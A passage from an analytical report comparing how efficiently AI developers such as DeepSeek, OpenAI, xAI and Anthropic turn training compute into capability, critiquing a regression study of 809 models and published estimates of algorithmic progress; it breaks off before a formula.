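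V4 came out 16 months after V3, so the multiplier would be about 6 if efficiency had improved fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed. The shortfall suggests that DeepSeek's pre-training improved more slowly than that, but the evidence is not strong. The rate is estimated from only two models, and V3.2's base had already received some extra training since V3. DeepSeek also trained Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. As with Llama 3.1 70B, that wastes training compute, so Flash probably understates what the V4 recipe can do.

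Most of the improvement in DeepSeek's finished models came after pre-training. V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024, and V3.2 scored 146.5 a year later with barely more pre-training compute. V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and its 13 August revision scored 155.2. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, the compute figure in the table is the same for both versions. These gains are larger than any gap in the comparisons of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI models released close together.

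However, they also use compute. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. A complete account would include the compute for all of this training, which the rule of six leaves out.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The leading American companies do not publish token or parameter counts for their best models, so comparisons among them depend on outside estimates. Their models are also more capable than the open-weight group. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, the trend line for the best models passed V4-Pro's score in July 2025, nine months before CAISI's test. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, based on standard reasoning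 tests.

The clearest case of a stronger closed model with less training compute is OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with its GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scores 137.6 on the index. GPT-5 came out just over five months later, in August, and scores 150.0. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Until GPT-5, each new GPT model had used more than the one before it.

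Epoch AI explains that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new reasoning techniques for post-training. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took little extra compute because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training give the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the benchmark.

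According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not have time to apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or to post-train a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model, and good training tasks, which take months to design. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding, so it did as much post-training as it could manage on a smaller model and released the result.

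OpenAI seems to have got roughly the improvement expected from GPT-4.5's extra pre-training compute, so the training run does not seem to have been botched, although post-training offered a better return at the time. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored as well as that relationship predicts, or slightly better. But GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so it should also have gained from better training recipes.

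That choice was a serious disadvantage in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the popular name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. On Epoch AI's general index, however, GPT-4.5 scores about three points higher than that model.

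The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 counts only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than that behind GPT-4.5, since it estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A company can make its final run look more efficient by spending more on experiments to find a better training method. This also affects how to read the DeepSeek figures, but it does not change how a law based on training compute would treat the two OpenAI models.

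If OpenAI's own models can differ this much within half a year, a large gap between two companies' models may exist only because one was released before a new technique and the other after it, rather than because one company is more skilled.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best candidate for a leading developer that got less from its compute than its rivals did. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guessed the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. It offered this as an aside, to explain why the models with the most training compute are not always the best ones, and gave no calculation.

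The index scores and Epoch AI's other estimates support the judgement for Grok 4. xAI released it on 9 July 2025, 29 days before GPT-5, and it scores 146.9 on the index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Since GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, it probably took less than Grok 4 as well. This argument combines three uncertain estimates and uses cost as a guide to compute. It indicates which model took more compute but not how much more.

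The open-weight models suggest that the gap between developers could be large. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4's score four to five months after its release. DeepSeek valued V3's final training run at $5.6 million, about a ninetieth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The two figures were calculated differently, and DeepSeek's excludes everything it later added to turn V3 into V3.2. Later developers could also copy existing reasoning methods and learn from stronger models. Even if adjusting for these differences shrank the ratio severalfold, Grok 4 would still look expensive for its score.

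Grok 3 is a less clear case. It scores 139.1, 1.4 points above GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and 1.5 points above GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released five days after the date that Epoch AI's data gives for Grok 3. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored slightly higher with far less compute, but it had post-training for long reasoning, which gave a large boost for little extra compute. Much of Grok 3's apparent inefficiency may therefore have the same cause as GPT-4.5's, which is that its developer put a lot of compute into pre-training just as post-training began to give better returns.

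Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was also very large and did not clearly beat its competitors' best models. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most of the leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. The companies that spent the most on a single run in this period often did not have the best model.

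### Level scores with undisclosed compute in September 2026

By September 2026 the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had nearly equal scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 51, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol.

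The order depends on the choice of tests. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. By 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had them tied, after version 4.3 of its index added a harder test of work in a computer terminal and a new test of office automation, both led by Astra. In Epoch AI's results, Astra leads overall and sets a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads on the separate software engineering scale, 167 to 164.

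These models came out at about the same time and are nearly equal in capability, but neither company has disclosed its training compute, so they can't be used to compare the companies at equal compute. Equal scores imply only similar effective compute. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the same compute with equally good recipes, or one could have used four times as much with a recipe a quarter as efficient. Estimating their compute from the scores would be circular.

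Artificial Analysis spent an average of $3.26 per task on Astra and $7.63 on Fable 5.1, and Astra reached the same score with about a third as many tokens. A developer can lower both the cost per task and the token count by using more compute in training, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI's recipe is more or less efficient than Anthropic's.

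## What a statistical study of 809 models attributes to the developer

Comparing many models from each company can in principle show whether one is consistently better at training, because chance differences between single models average out. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They use "secret sauce" to mean know-how that lets one company get higher scores than others from the same training compute. They conclude that it exists but matters mainly for smaller models, and that the best models improved mostly because companies used more compute.

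### How the regression works

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. The researchers added scores for closed models and some large open ones, took token counts from the developers' publications, and calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, adjusting the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

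A regression finds the weights with which several factors together best predict an outcome. Here the outcome is the logit of the score, ln(y / (1 − y)) for a score y between 0 and 1. The logit is 0 at a score of 50%. It suits tests on which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as compute grows. The equation is:

logit of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

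The slope of 0.789 means that ten times as much compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect covers improvements that all developers share. It compares models from October 2023 to June 2024, and from July 2024 to March 2025, with those of the year before. The developer effect is how far a company's models score, on average, above or below what their compute and date predict. Ten companies have their own effect: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese company 01.AI. The regression groups all other developers by size and uses the small ones as the reference. The model effect is what remains unexplained for each model.

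Dividing an effect by the slope converts it into a compute multiplier M:

M = 10^(effect / slope)

The effect for the last period is 0.692, so M = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5. A typical developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to reach the same score. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Amodei's guess of fourfold.

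However, the effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period, so the regression shows no shared progress between the two. This result is hard to believe, and a likely reason for it is that the leaderboard dates models by when they were uploaded. A version fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) in 2025 from a 2023 base model counts as a 2025 model.

### What the shares of variation measure

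Mertens and colleagues divide the variation in scores among the factors with the Shapley value, which averages how much each factor improves the fit over every possible order of adding the factors. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 models from the ten major developers. In these two samples, developer effects explain 14% to 18%, shared progress explains 3% to 10%, and the model effect accounts for the remaining 32% to 47%. When the researchers split the 122 models into a high-compute half and a low-compute half, the developer share rises to as much as 34%.

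These shares depend on which models are in the sample. Compute explains a lot partly because models at the 95th percentile use 1,321 times as much of it as those at the 5th. In a sample of models with equal compute, it would explain nothing. The developer share rises when the sample is split by size because each half covers a narrower range of compute. A developer share of 14% is therefore compatible with large gaps between developers at matched compute, and the compute multipliers are a better guide to those gaps.

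The claim that scale accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from a separate calculation. It compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Their adjusted scores were 30.2% and 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 on the logit scale. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. By this calculation, the added compute alone could have produced the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

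Below the frontier, by contrast, Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about 1.3e23 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 2.5e21 FLOP, about 50 times less. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the compute needed to score above 15% fell about 8,000-fold.

### How the ten companies compare

In the full sample, every major developer is more efficient than the small ones. DeepSeek has the lowest multiplier of these, at 2.3, while Microsoft's is about 60 and Nvidia's about 61. The small developers are a poor reference because many only fine-tuned models that larger companies had trained. Comparing the major developers with one another avoids this problem.

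The table converts the differences between the study's published developer effects into compute multipliers relative to Meta. Each column comes from a separate regression with its own slope (0.789, 0.885 and 0.467, from left to right), so the sizes of the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Developer | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The larger 61 of those |
|---|---|---|---|
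| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Alibaba | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Google | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 1.6 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1.8 | 52 |
| 01.AI | 4.8 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 17 | 9.5 |
| Nvidia | 13 | 20 | 0.00005 |

Among the larger models, DeepSeek's multiplier is about seven times Meta's. The leading American closed-model companies are close together. xAI's multiplier is 1.7 times OpenAI's and 2.9 times Anthropic's. In the middle column, those three companies' multipliers are within about 15% of one another.

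Some of the other figures are implausible. Nvidia has the most efficient recipe in two columns, but in the third, Meta's is about 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's. No real difference in skill could be that large. A few odd entries among Nvidia's larger models are a more likely cause, and the flat slope for larger models exaggerates their effect. With that slope, a gap of 0.5 on the logit scale converts to a 12-fold difference in compute, compared with less than threefold with the slope for the smaller half, 1.096.

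The ratio between DeepSeek and Meta also ranges from 0.5 to more than 7, depending on the sample. Some variation is natural, because a company can be good at training large models and ordinary at training small ones. But a company's place in the ranking depends at least as much on which of its models are in the sample as on any fixed level of skill.

The estimates for closed developers are especially uncertain in the full sample. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692. A standard error measures how far an estimate could be off by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. OpenAI's multiplier over the small developers could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550. Microsoft's range is much narrower, from about 37 to 99.

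Most of the uncertainty in OpenAI's estimate comes from the slope. OpenAI's models used far more compute than the small developers' models, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the score the regression predicts at that scale. Anthropic and xAI have the same problem, and the error would push all three in the same direction. Comparisons among these three are therefore more reliable than comparisons with small developers. The standard errors in effect treat each company's average as exact, however few of its models are in the data, so Microsoft's narrow range is less reassuring than it looks.

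Mertens and colleagues checked whether the developer effects come from the statistical method. Because the periods are long, a company that released most of its models late in a period might look efficient for that reason alone. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth monthly trend gave similar developer effects. Two other versions of the S-shaped curve also gave similar results, as did adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list of major developers. The developer effects are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one formula. The researchers had too few models per company to test whether a company's effect changes over time. If a company improves faster than the field, part of its improvement is counted in the model effects.

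A positive developer effect may come partly from good design choices, including ones the company publishes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) found that information about a model's design improves predictions of its test scores by a relative 3% to 28%, compared with using only its size and token count. One such design choice is the share of code in the training data, where the trade-off between performance on language tasks and on coding tasks falls at 15% to 25%.

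### Errors in the compute figures

Those checks can't correct wrong compute figures, and several of the study's figures look wrong by large factors. The study gives DeepSeek-V3 about 6e25 FLOP instead of 3.3e24. The higher figure is consistent with counting all of the model's parameters rather than only the active ones. It overstates V3's compute about 18-fold and understates its efficiency by the same factor, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek looks like the least efficient major developer in the full sample. Using the study's compute figures and its slope for larger models, V3's recipe is only 1.3 times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B's. Counting only active parameters raises that to about 23 times. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may have the same problem.

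The study took its parameter and token counts for leading proprietary models from the *Models Table*, a database of estimates by Alan D. Thompson, who is not the Thompson who co-wrote the study. Alan D. Thompson (2026) says he bases the estimates on prices, chip supply, news reports, private conversations with companies and jumps in benchmark scores. An entry of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. His estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 matched the number Elon Musk gave in November 2025, but the public list of models on the same website as the database gives only 928 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the *Models Table* counts total rather than active parameters.

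Thompson uses MMLU-Pro, among other tests, to estimate the compute of closed models, so for these models the regression predicts MMLU-Pro scores from figures partly based on those scores. This can make an unusually efficient company look ordinary, and it may partly explain the close agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The study's estimates for individual models can be far off. It puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6, or about 4e27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 6.4e25, which is 62 times less, but it labels that figure low-precision and seems to have also derived it from benchmark scores. Hardware provides better evidence. To estimate what GPT-4.5 cost, Epoch AI assumed a training run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second per chip and 30% to 50% utilisation, that run would use about 9e25 to 7e26 FLOP.

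The study's figure is more than five times the top of this range. Even 100,000 chips running at peak speed for 165 days would have performed only about 1.4e27 FLOP. The study's figure is also about eight times the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

With the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 120 to 900 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, instead of 5,000 times. If the slope stays at 0.789, the additional compute contributed 1.6 to 2.3 of the 2.5 gain in the best model's score, or 64% to 92%. Compute remains the largest factor, but the other factors account for more of the gain than the study suggests, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency becomes much smaller or disappears.

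To address possible doubts about the outside estimates, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, on 793 models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with an adjusted score of 73.2%. They attribute 1.5 of the gain on the logit scale since Llama 2 70B to compute. The two models' scores imply a total gain of 1.8, so compute again appears to account for most of it, although the components in the published breakdown add up to only 1.2.

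This reply removes one source of error but makes the result depend on another, because the study overstates V3's compute 18-fold. Measured with active parameters, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, instead of about 80 times. With the same slope, the extra compute would contribute about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the gain, and better recipes would explain most of the improvement. A full correction could change this share, because it would need to recount every mixture-of-experts model and estimate the slope again. Even so, the claim about the frontier depends heavily on one or two compute figures.

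The compute figures for some small models are probably too low. At 2.5e21 FLOP, Minitron 4B would have seen only about 100 billion tokens in training, far fewer than developers normally use for a model of its size. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a larger trained model (pruning) and then training what was left to imitate the larger one. The study's figure seems to count only this last step. Epoch AI counts the compute for a pre-trained base model as part of the new model's total. Applying that rule would raise Minitron's compute considerably, and the 50-fold reduction in compute since Flan-UL2 would shrink or vanish.

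Microsoft's high multiplier may have a similar explanation, because it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by stronger models. The study counts such teacher models as a possible form of secret sauce. This makes sense for measuring how little compute a company needs to train a small model, but not for measuring all the compute behind the model's abilities, which includes the compute used to train the teachers.

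### The 41-fold spread between models of one company

Two models from the same company can differ more in efficiency than the averages of most companies do. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With equal compute, the two would score about 65% and 35%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH test, the spread is 186-fold. The researchers attribute the differences to experiments, fine-tuning and specialisation. Specialisation probably explains the wider spread in mathematics, since a company that trains one model specifically for mathematics will get a far higher score from the same compute.

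Some of the spread comes from errors in the data, which also end up in the model effect. If the recorded compute for a model is ten times too high, the regression predicts a higher score than the model gets, and the shortfall counts as inefficiency. If the recorded compute is too low, the model looks more efficient than it is.

Errors in compute estimates could by themselves make models appear to differ widely in efficiency. Suppose every model were equally efficient, but researchers knew each model's compute only to within a factor of ten with 90% confidence, the range Epoch AI gives its "likely" estimates. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile would appear about 36 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If researchers knew compute to within a factor of three with the same confidence, it would appear about 5.5 times as efficient.

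A measured spread of 41 implies a real spread of about 27 if the compute figures are accurate to within a factor of three, but only about 2.6 if they are accurate to within a factor of ten. The real spread is probably closer to 27, because seven of the ten major developers release open-weight models, whose compute is easier to establish. But the study's errors for mixture-of-experts and pruned models can be larger than a factor of three.

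Random errors in compute also flatten the slope, and dividing by a flatter slope turns the same gap in scores into a larger multiplier. Errors in the scores add to the spread too. Recording a true score of 50% as 53% makes a model look 1.4 times as efficient as it is, and recording a true 15% as 18% makes it look 1.9 times as efficient. Some of the scores come from the developers' own tests, so errors of this size are plausible.

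Fine-tuned versions of the same model create another problem. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, an average of more than three entries each. A fine-tuned version with no token count gets the same compute as its base model, so any difference in their scores counts as a model or developer effect. Such differences reflect how well people adapted a finished model rather than how efficiently it was trained.

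Mertens and colleagues report that counting fine-tuning tokens makes little difference, because there are few of them compared with pre-training tokens. That supports their compute figures for fine-tuned models, but the 770 entries are still not 770 independent training runs. The problem is smaller among the 122 models from major developers, which the 41-fold figure is based on, but companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia also release several versions of one base model.

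Even a real spread much smaller than 41-fold would matter for compute thresholds, which apply to individual models rather than to a company's average.

### Models that the data leave out

The study excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data do not capture the compute these models use when they answer questions. When the researchers included them, the Shapley shares stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Ten models out of more than 800 can hardly change the overall shares, so the change at the frontier is more informative.

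The exclusion also leaves out what was probably the largest efficiency gain of the period. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning techniques, which is more than the regression's 7.5-fold estimate for all shared progress. The regression can't show how much companies differed in how early or how well they adopted these techniques.

The study also assumes that the slope stays the same over time. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope vary by period, and estimated 0.642 for the first period and 0.802 for the last. The change is not statistically significant because its uncertainty is larger than the change itself, so the data are consistent with either a constant slope or a rising one. If the slope did rise by 25%, the newer recipes' advantage over the older ones would grow by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute.

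The data end in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5, very likely with less training compute. Leaving out GPT-5 makes it easier to conclude that scale drives the frontier.

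## Estimates of algorithmic progress over time and what they imply for gaps between developers

Comparing models released months apart requires an estimate of how fast the whole field improves. Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, but published estimates run from less than twofold to about 60-fold. The same rate can be used to estimate how much developers differ. If one developer's methods are six months behind another's, the gap in the compute they need equals six months of progress at that rate. However, some of the main estimates assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which can badly distort the result.

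### Adding time to a scaling law

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, which is a formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published this one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other symbols from data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data.

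To measure algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) by factors that grow exponentially with time, so that a model from 2022 performs like an older model with more parameters and more data. Training compute is about 6ND, so if the parameters and data needed each halved every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

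The researchers fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 6.4). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, puts the rate at two- to sixfold a year.

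This estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses the gains from reasoning techniques. It also doesn't separate the effects of better training data from those of better algorithms. The trend implies that algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but every reduction the researchers found in their data was smaller than 10,000-fold. Developers tended to adopt new methods and use more compute at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

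### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

A simpler method needs no scaling law. Researchers pick a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to those models' compute over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used this method in 2020 to show that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold.

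Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the score used to compare old and new methods. Old methods need only a little more compute to reach an easy score but an enormous amount more to reach a hard one, so progress looks faster when the score is harder. In a study of image classifiers, Epoch AI found that the choice of score could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the method to language models, using the capability scale from their *Rosetta Stone* paper. The compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, depending on the band of scores, with a median of about tenfold. They also point out that the method can count differences between developers as progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. That saving is mostly a difference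 between OpenAI and xAI, but the method treats it as a month of progress, which would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

The main estimate uses the slope from the Llama families to work out the quality of each model's recipe, then measures how quickly that quality rose. Among models that set new capability records, it rose fast enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Among the models with the best recipes at each date, the cut was about ninefold. This method lets every model have its own efficiency, so it does not assume that developers are equally efficient, but the result depends on which developers set the records. It also depends heavily on the slope. Estimating the slope from all models lowered the rates to 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold.

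### The 60-fold estimate of catch-up progress

The highest prominent estimate came in December 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Artificial Analysis's index and the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". A subjectively weighted average across score levels gave a 57-fold reduction in compute a year, while the median gave 16-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

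Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. Unlike the first developer, followers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the outputs of stronger models. The leading developers may therefore improve their own training recipes much more slowly than catch-up progress suggests.

One objection to the estimate is that the first developer to reach a score may be inefficient, which makes the next developer's ordinary efficiency look like rapid progress. At one score level, the trend starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The calculated rate at that level is about 30,000-fold a year, and removing Grok 3 lowers it to about 3,300-fold, which is still implausibly high. But inefficient developers do not explain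 the whole result, because removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the overall average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

Errors in the compute figures can also distort the estimate. The method uses the model with the least training compute at each score, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong. Newer models may also be better tuned to benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which partly replaces training compute with compute used to run the model.

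MIRI also compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba, so differences between developers can't explain the result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5 72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That works out to a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year. The two base models were close in ability, so reasoning can't account for the whole gain. However, Alibaba had switched from a dense design to a mixture of experts, which is a one-time change.

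### Why the estimates range so widely

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the total training compute, including post-training, needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that different methods all pointed to rapid progress by coincidence.

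One of Ho's examples gives a lower figure, a two- to fivefold improvement a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho estimated the improvement by using OpenAI's older models to work out how MMLU scores rise with compute. Over five years, it compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold. Because OpenAI made both models, differences between developers can't explain the gap in scores, although gpt-oss-20b may have benefited from the outputs of stronger models.

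Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could produce tenfold progress every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but their designs do not look different enough for that. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data and some from methods that help more in larger training runs, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest.

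A more sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, gives a lower rate for algorithms alone. It argues that core algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure excludes the adoption of the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed.

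The essay checks its view against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. The essay suggests this difference could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from engineering that leaves the FLOP count unchanged, 5 from better algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two improve algorithmic efficiency, by a combined factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. The split is a guess by someone who reports no experience of training language models. Still, it shows how a large fall in cost can be consistent with a modest rate of progress measured in FLOP.

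In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pooled four estimates of algorithmic progress and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It gave half the weight to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers a rate of about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli chose that estimate because the 2026 paper is about the cost of running AI systems that do research, not the cost of training them. The pooled figure is therefore a weak guide to training efficiency.

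Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count. Estimates for algorithms alone are mostly below twofold a year. Estimates for pre-training that include better data are around threefold, and Ho's guess of tenfold adds post-training. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures also include gains from imitating stronger models. Rates between threefold and tenfold are the most relevant for comparing companies that develop their own recipes. The two higher rates would exaggerate the gap, because imitation helps the company that is behind.

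### How differences between developers distort the rate

The 2024 formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so a large company and a university group that trained models in the same month would get equal value from the same parameters and data. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this assumption can bias the result.

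Whitfill adds a term for each developer's own advantage. In a simplified version that considers only data, the equation is:

log(loss) = constant − β × log(training tokens) − γ × years − β × developer's advantage

Here β is how much the loss falls as the amount of data increases, and γ is how much the loss falls each year when the amount of data is fixed. The rate of progress is γ / β, the yearly growth in how much each token is worth. The 2024 formula leaves out the last term.

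Leaving it out would do little harm if a developer's advantage had nothing to do with how much data it used. But developers often decide how large a training run to make after testing their methods in smaller experiments, so the two are probably related. The direction of the relationship determines the direction of the error:

- **Better recipes go with more data.** This could happen if companies with strong data engineering also have the best algorithms. Their large runs do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimate of β comes out too high, and progress looks slower than it is.
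- **Better recipes go with less data.** A company with better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest run and have no reason to make a larger one. Large runs then look disappointing, the estimate of β comes out too low, and progress looks faster than it is.

Whitfill tested this with artificial data, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the developer's advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

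There is some evidence that the 2024 study overstates progress. It estimated β at about 0.04, while scaling experiments that keep the recipe fixed find about 0.37. An estimate of β that is nine times too low would make the estimated rate of progress about nine times too high. Taken literally, this would mean that the compute needed halves in more than six years rather than 8.4 months, so a six-month lag would hardly matter. Whitfill presents this only as a first-pass argument, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

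The direction of the bias may depend on which models are in the sample. Among the large models of 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek got more from a small run than Meta or xAI got from much larger ones. A sample made up mostly of such cases would make progress look too fast. In a sample with many university groups and small companies, the biggest developers may have both the most compute and the best recipes, which would make progress look too slow. The 2024 study drew on about 200 papers and probably included many small developers, but its low β suggests that it overstated progress. It is unclear which effect was stronger.

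Including a separate effect for each developer in the regression removes part of the problem. With this method, Mertens and colleagues found 7.5-fold progress shared across developers, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is within the range of threefold to tenfold.

### Converting a lag into a compute multiplier

If a developer is a known number of months behind and the field improves at a steady rate, the compute multiplier between it and the leader is:

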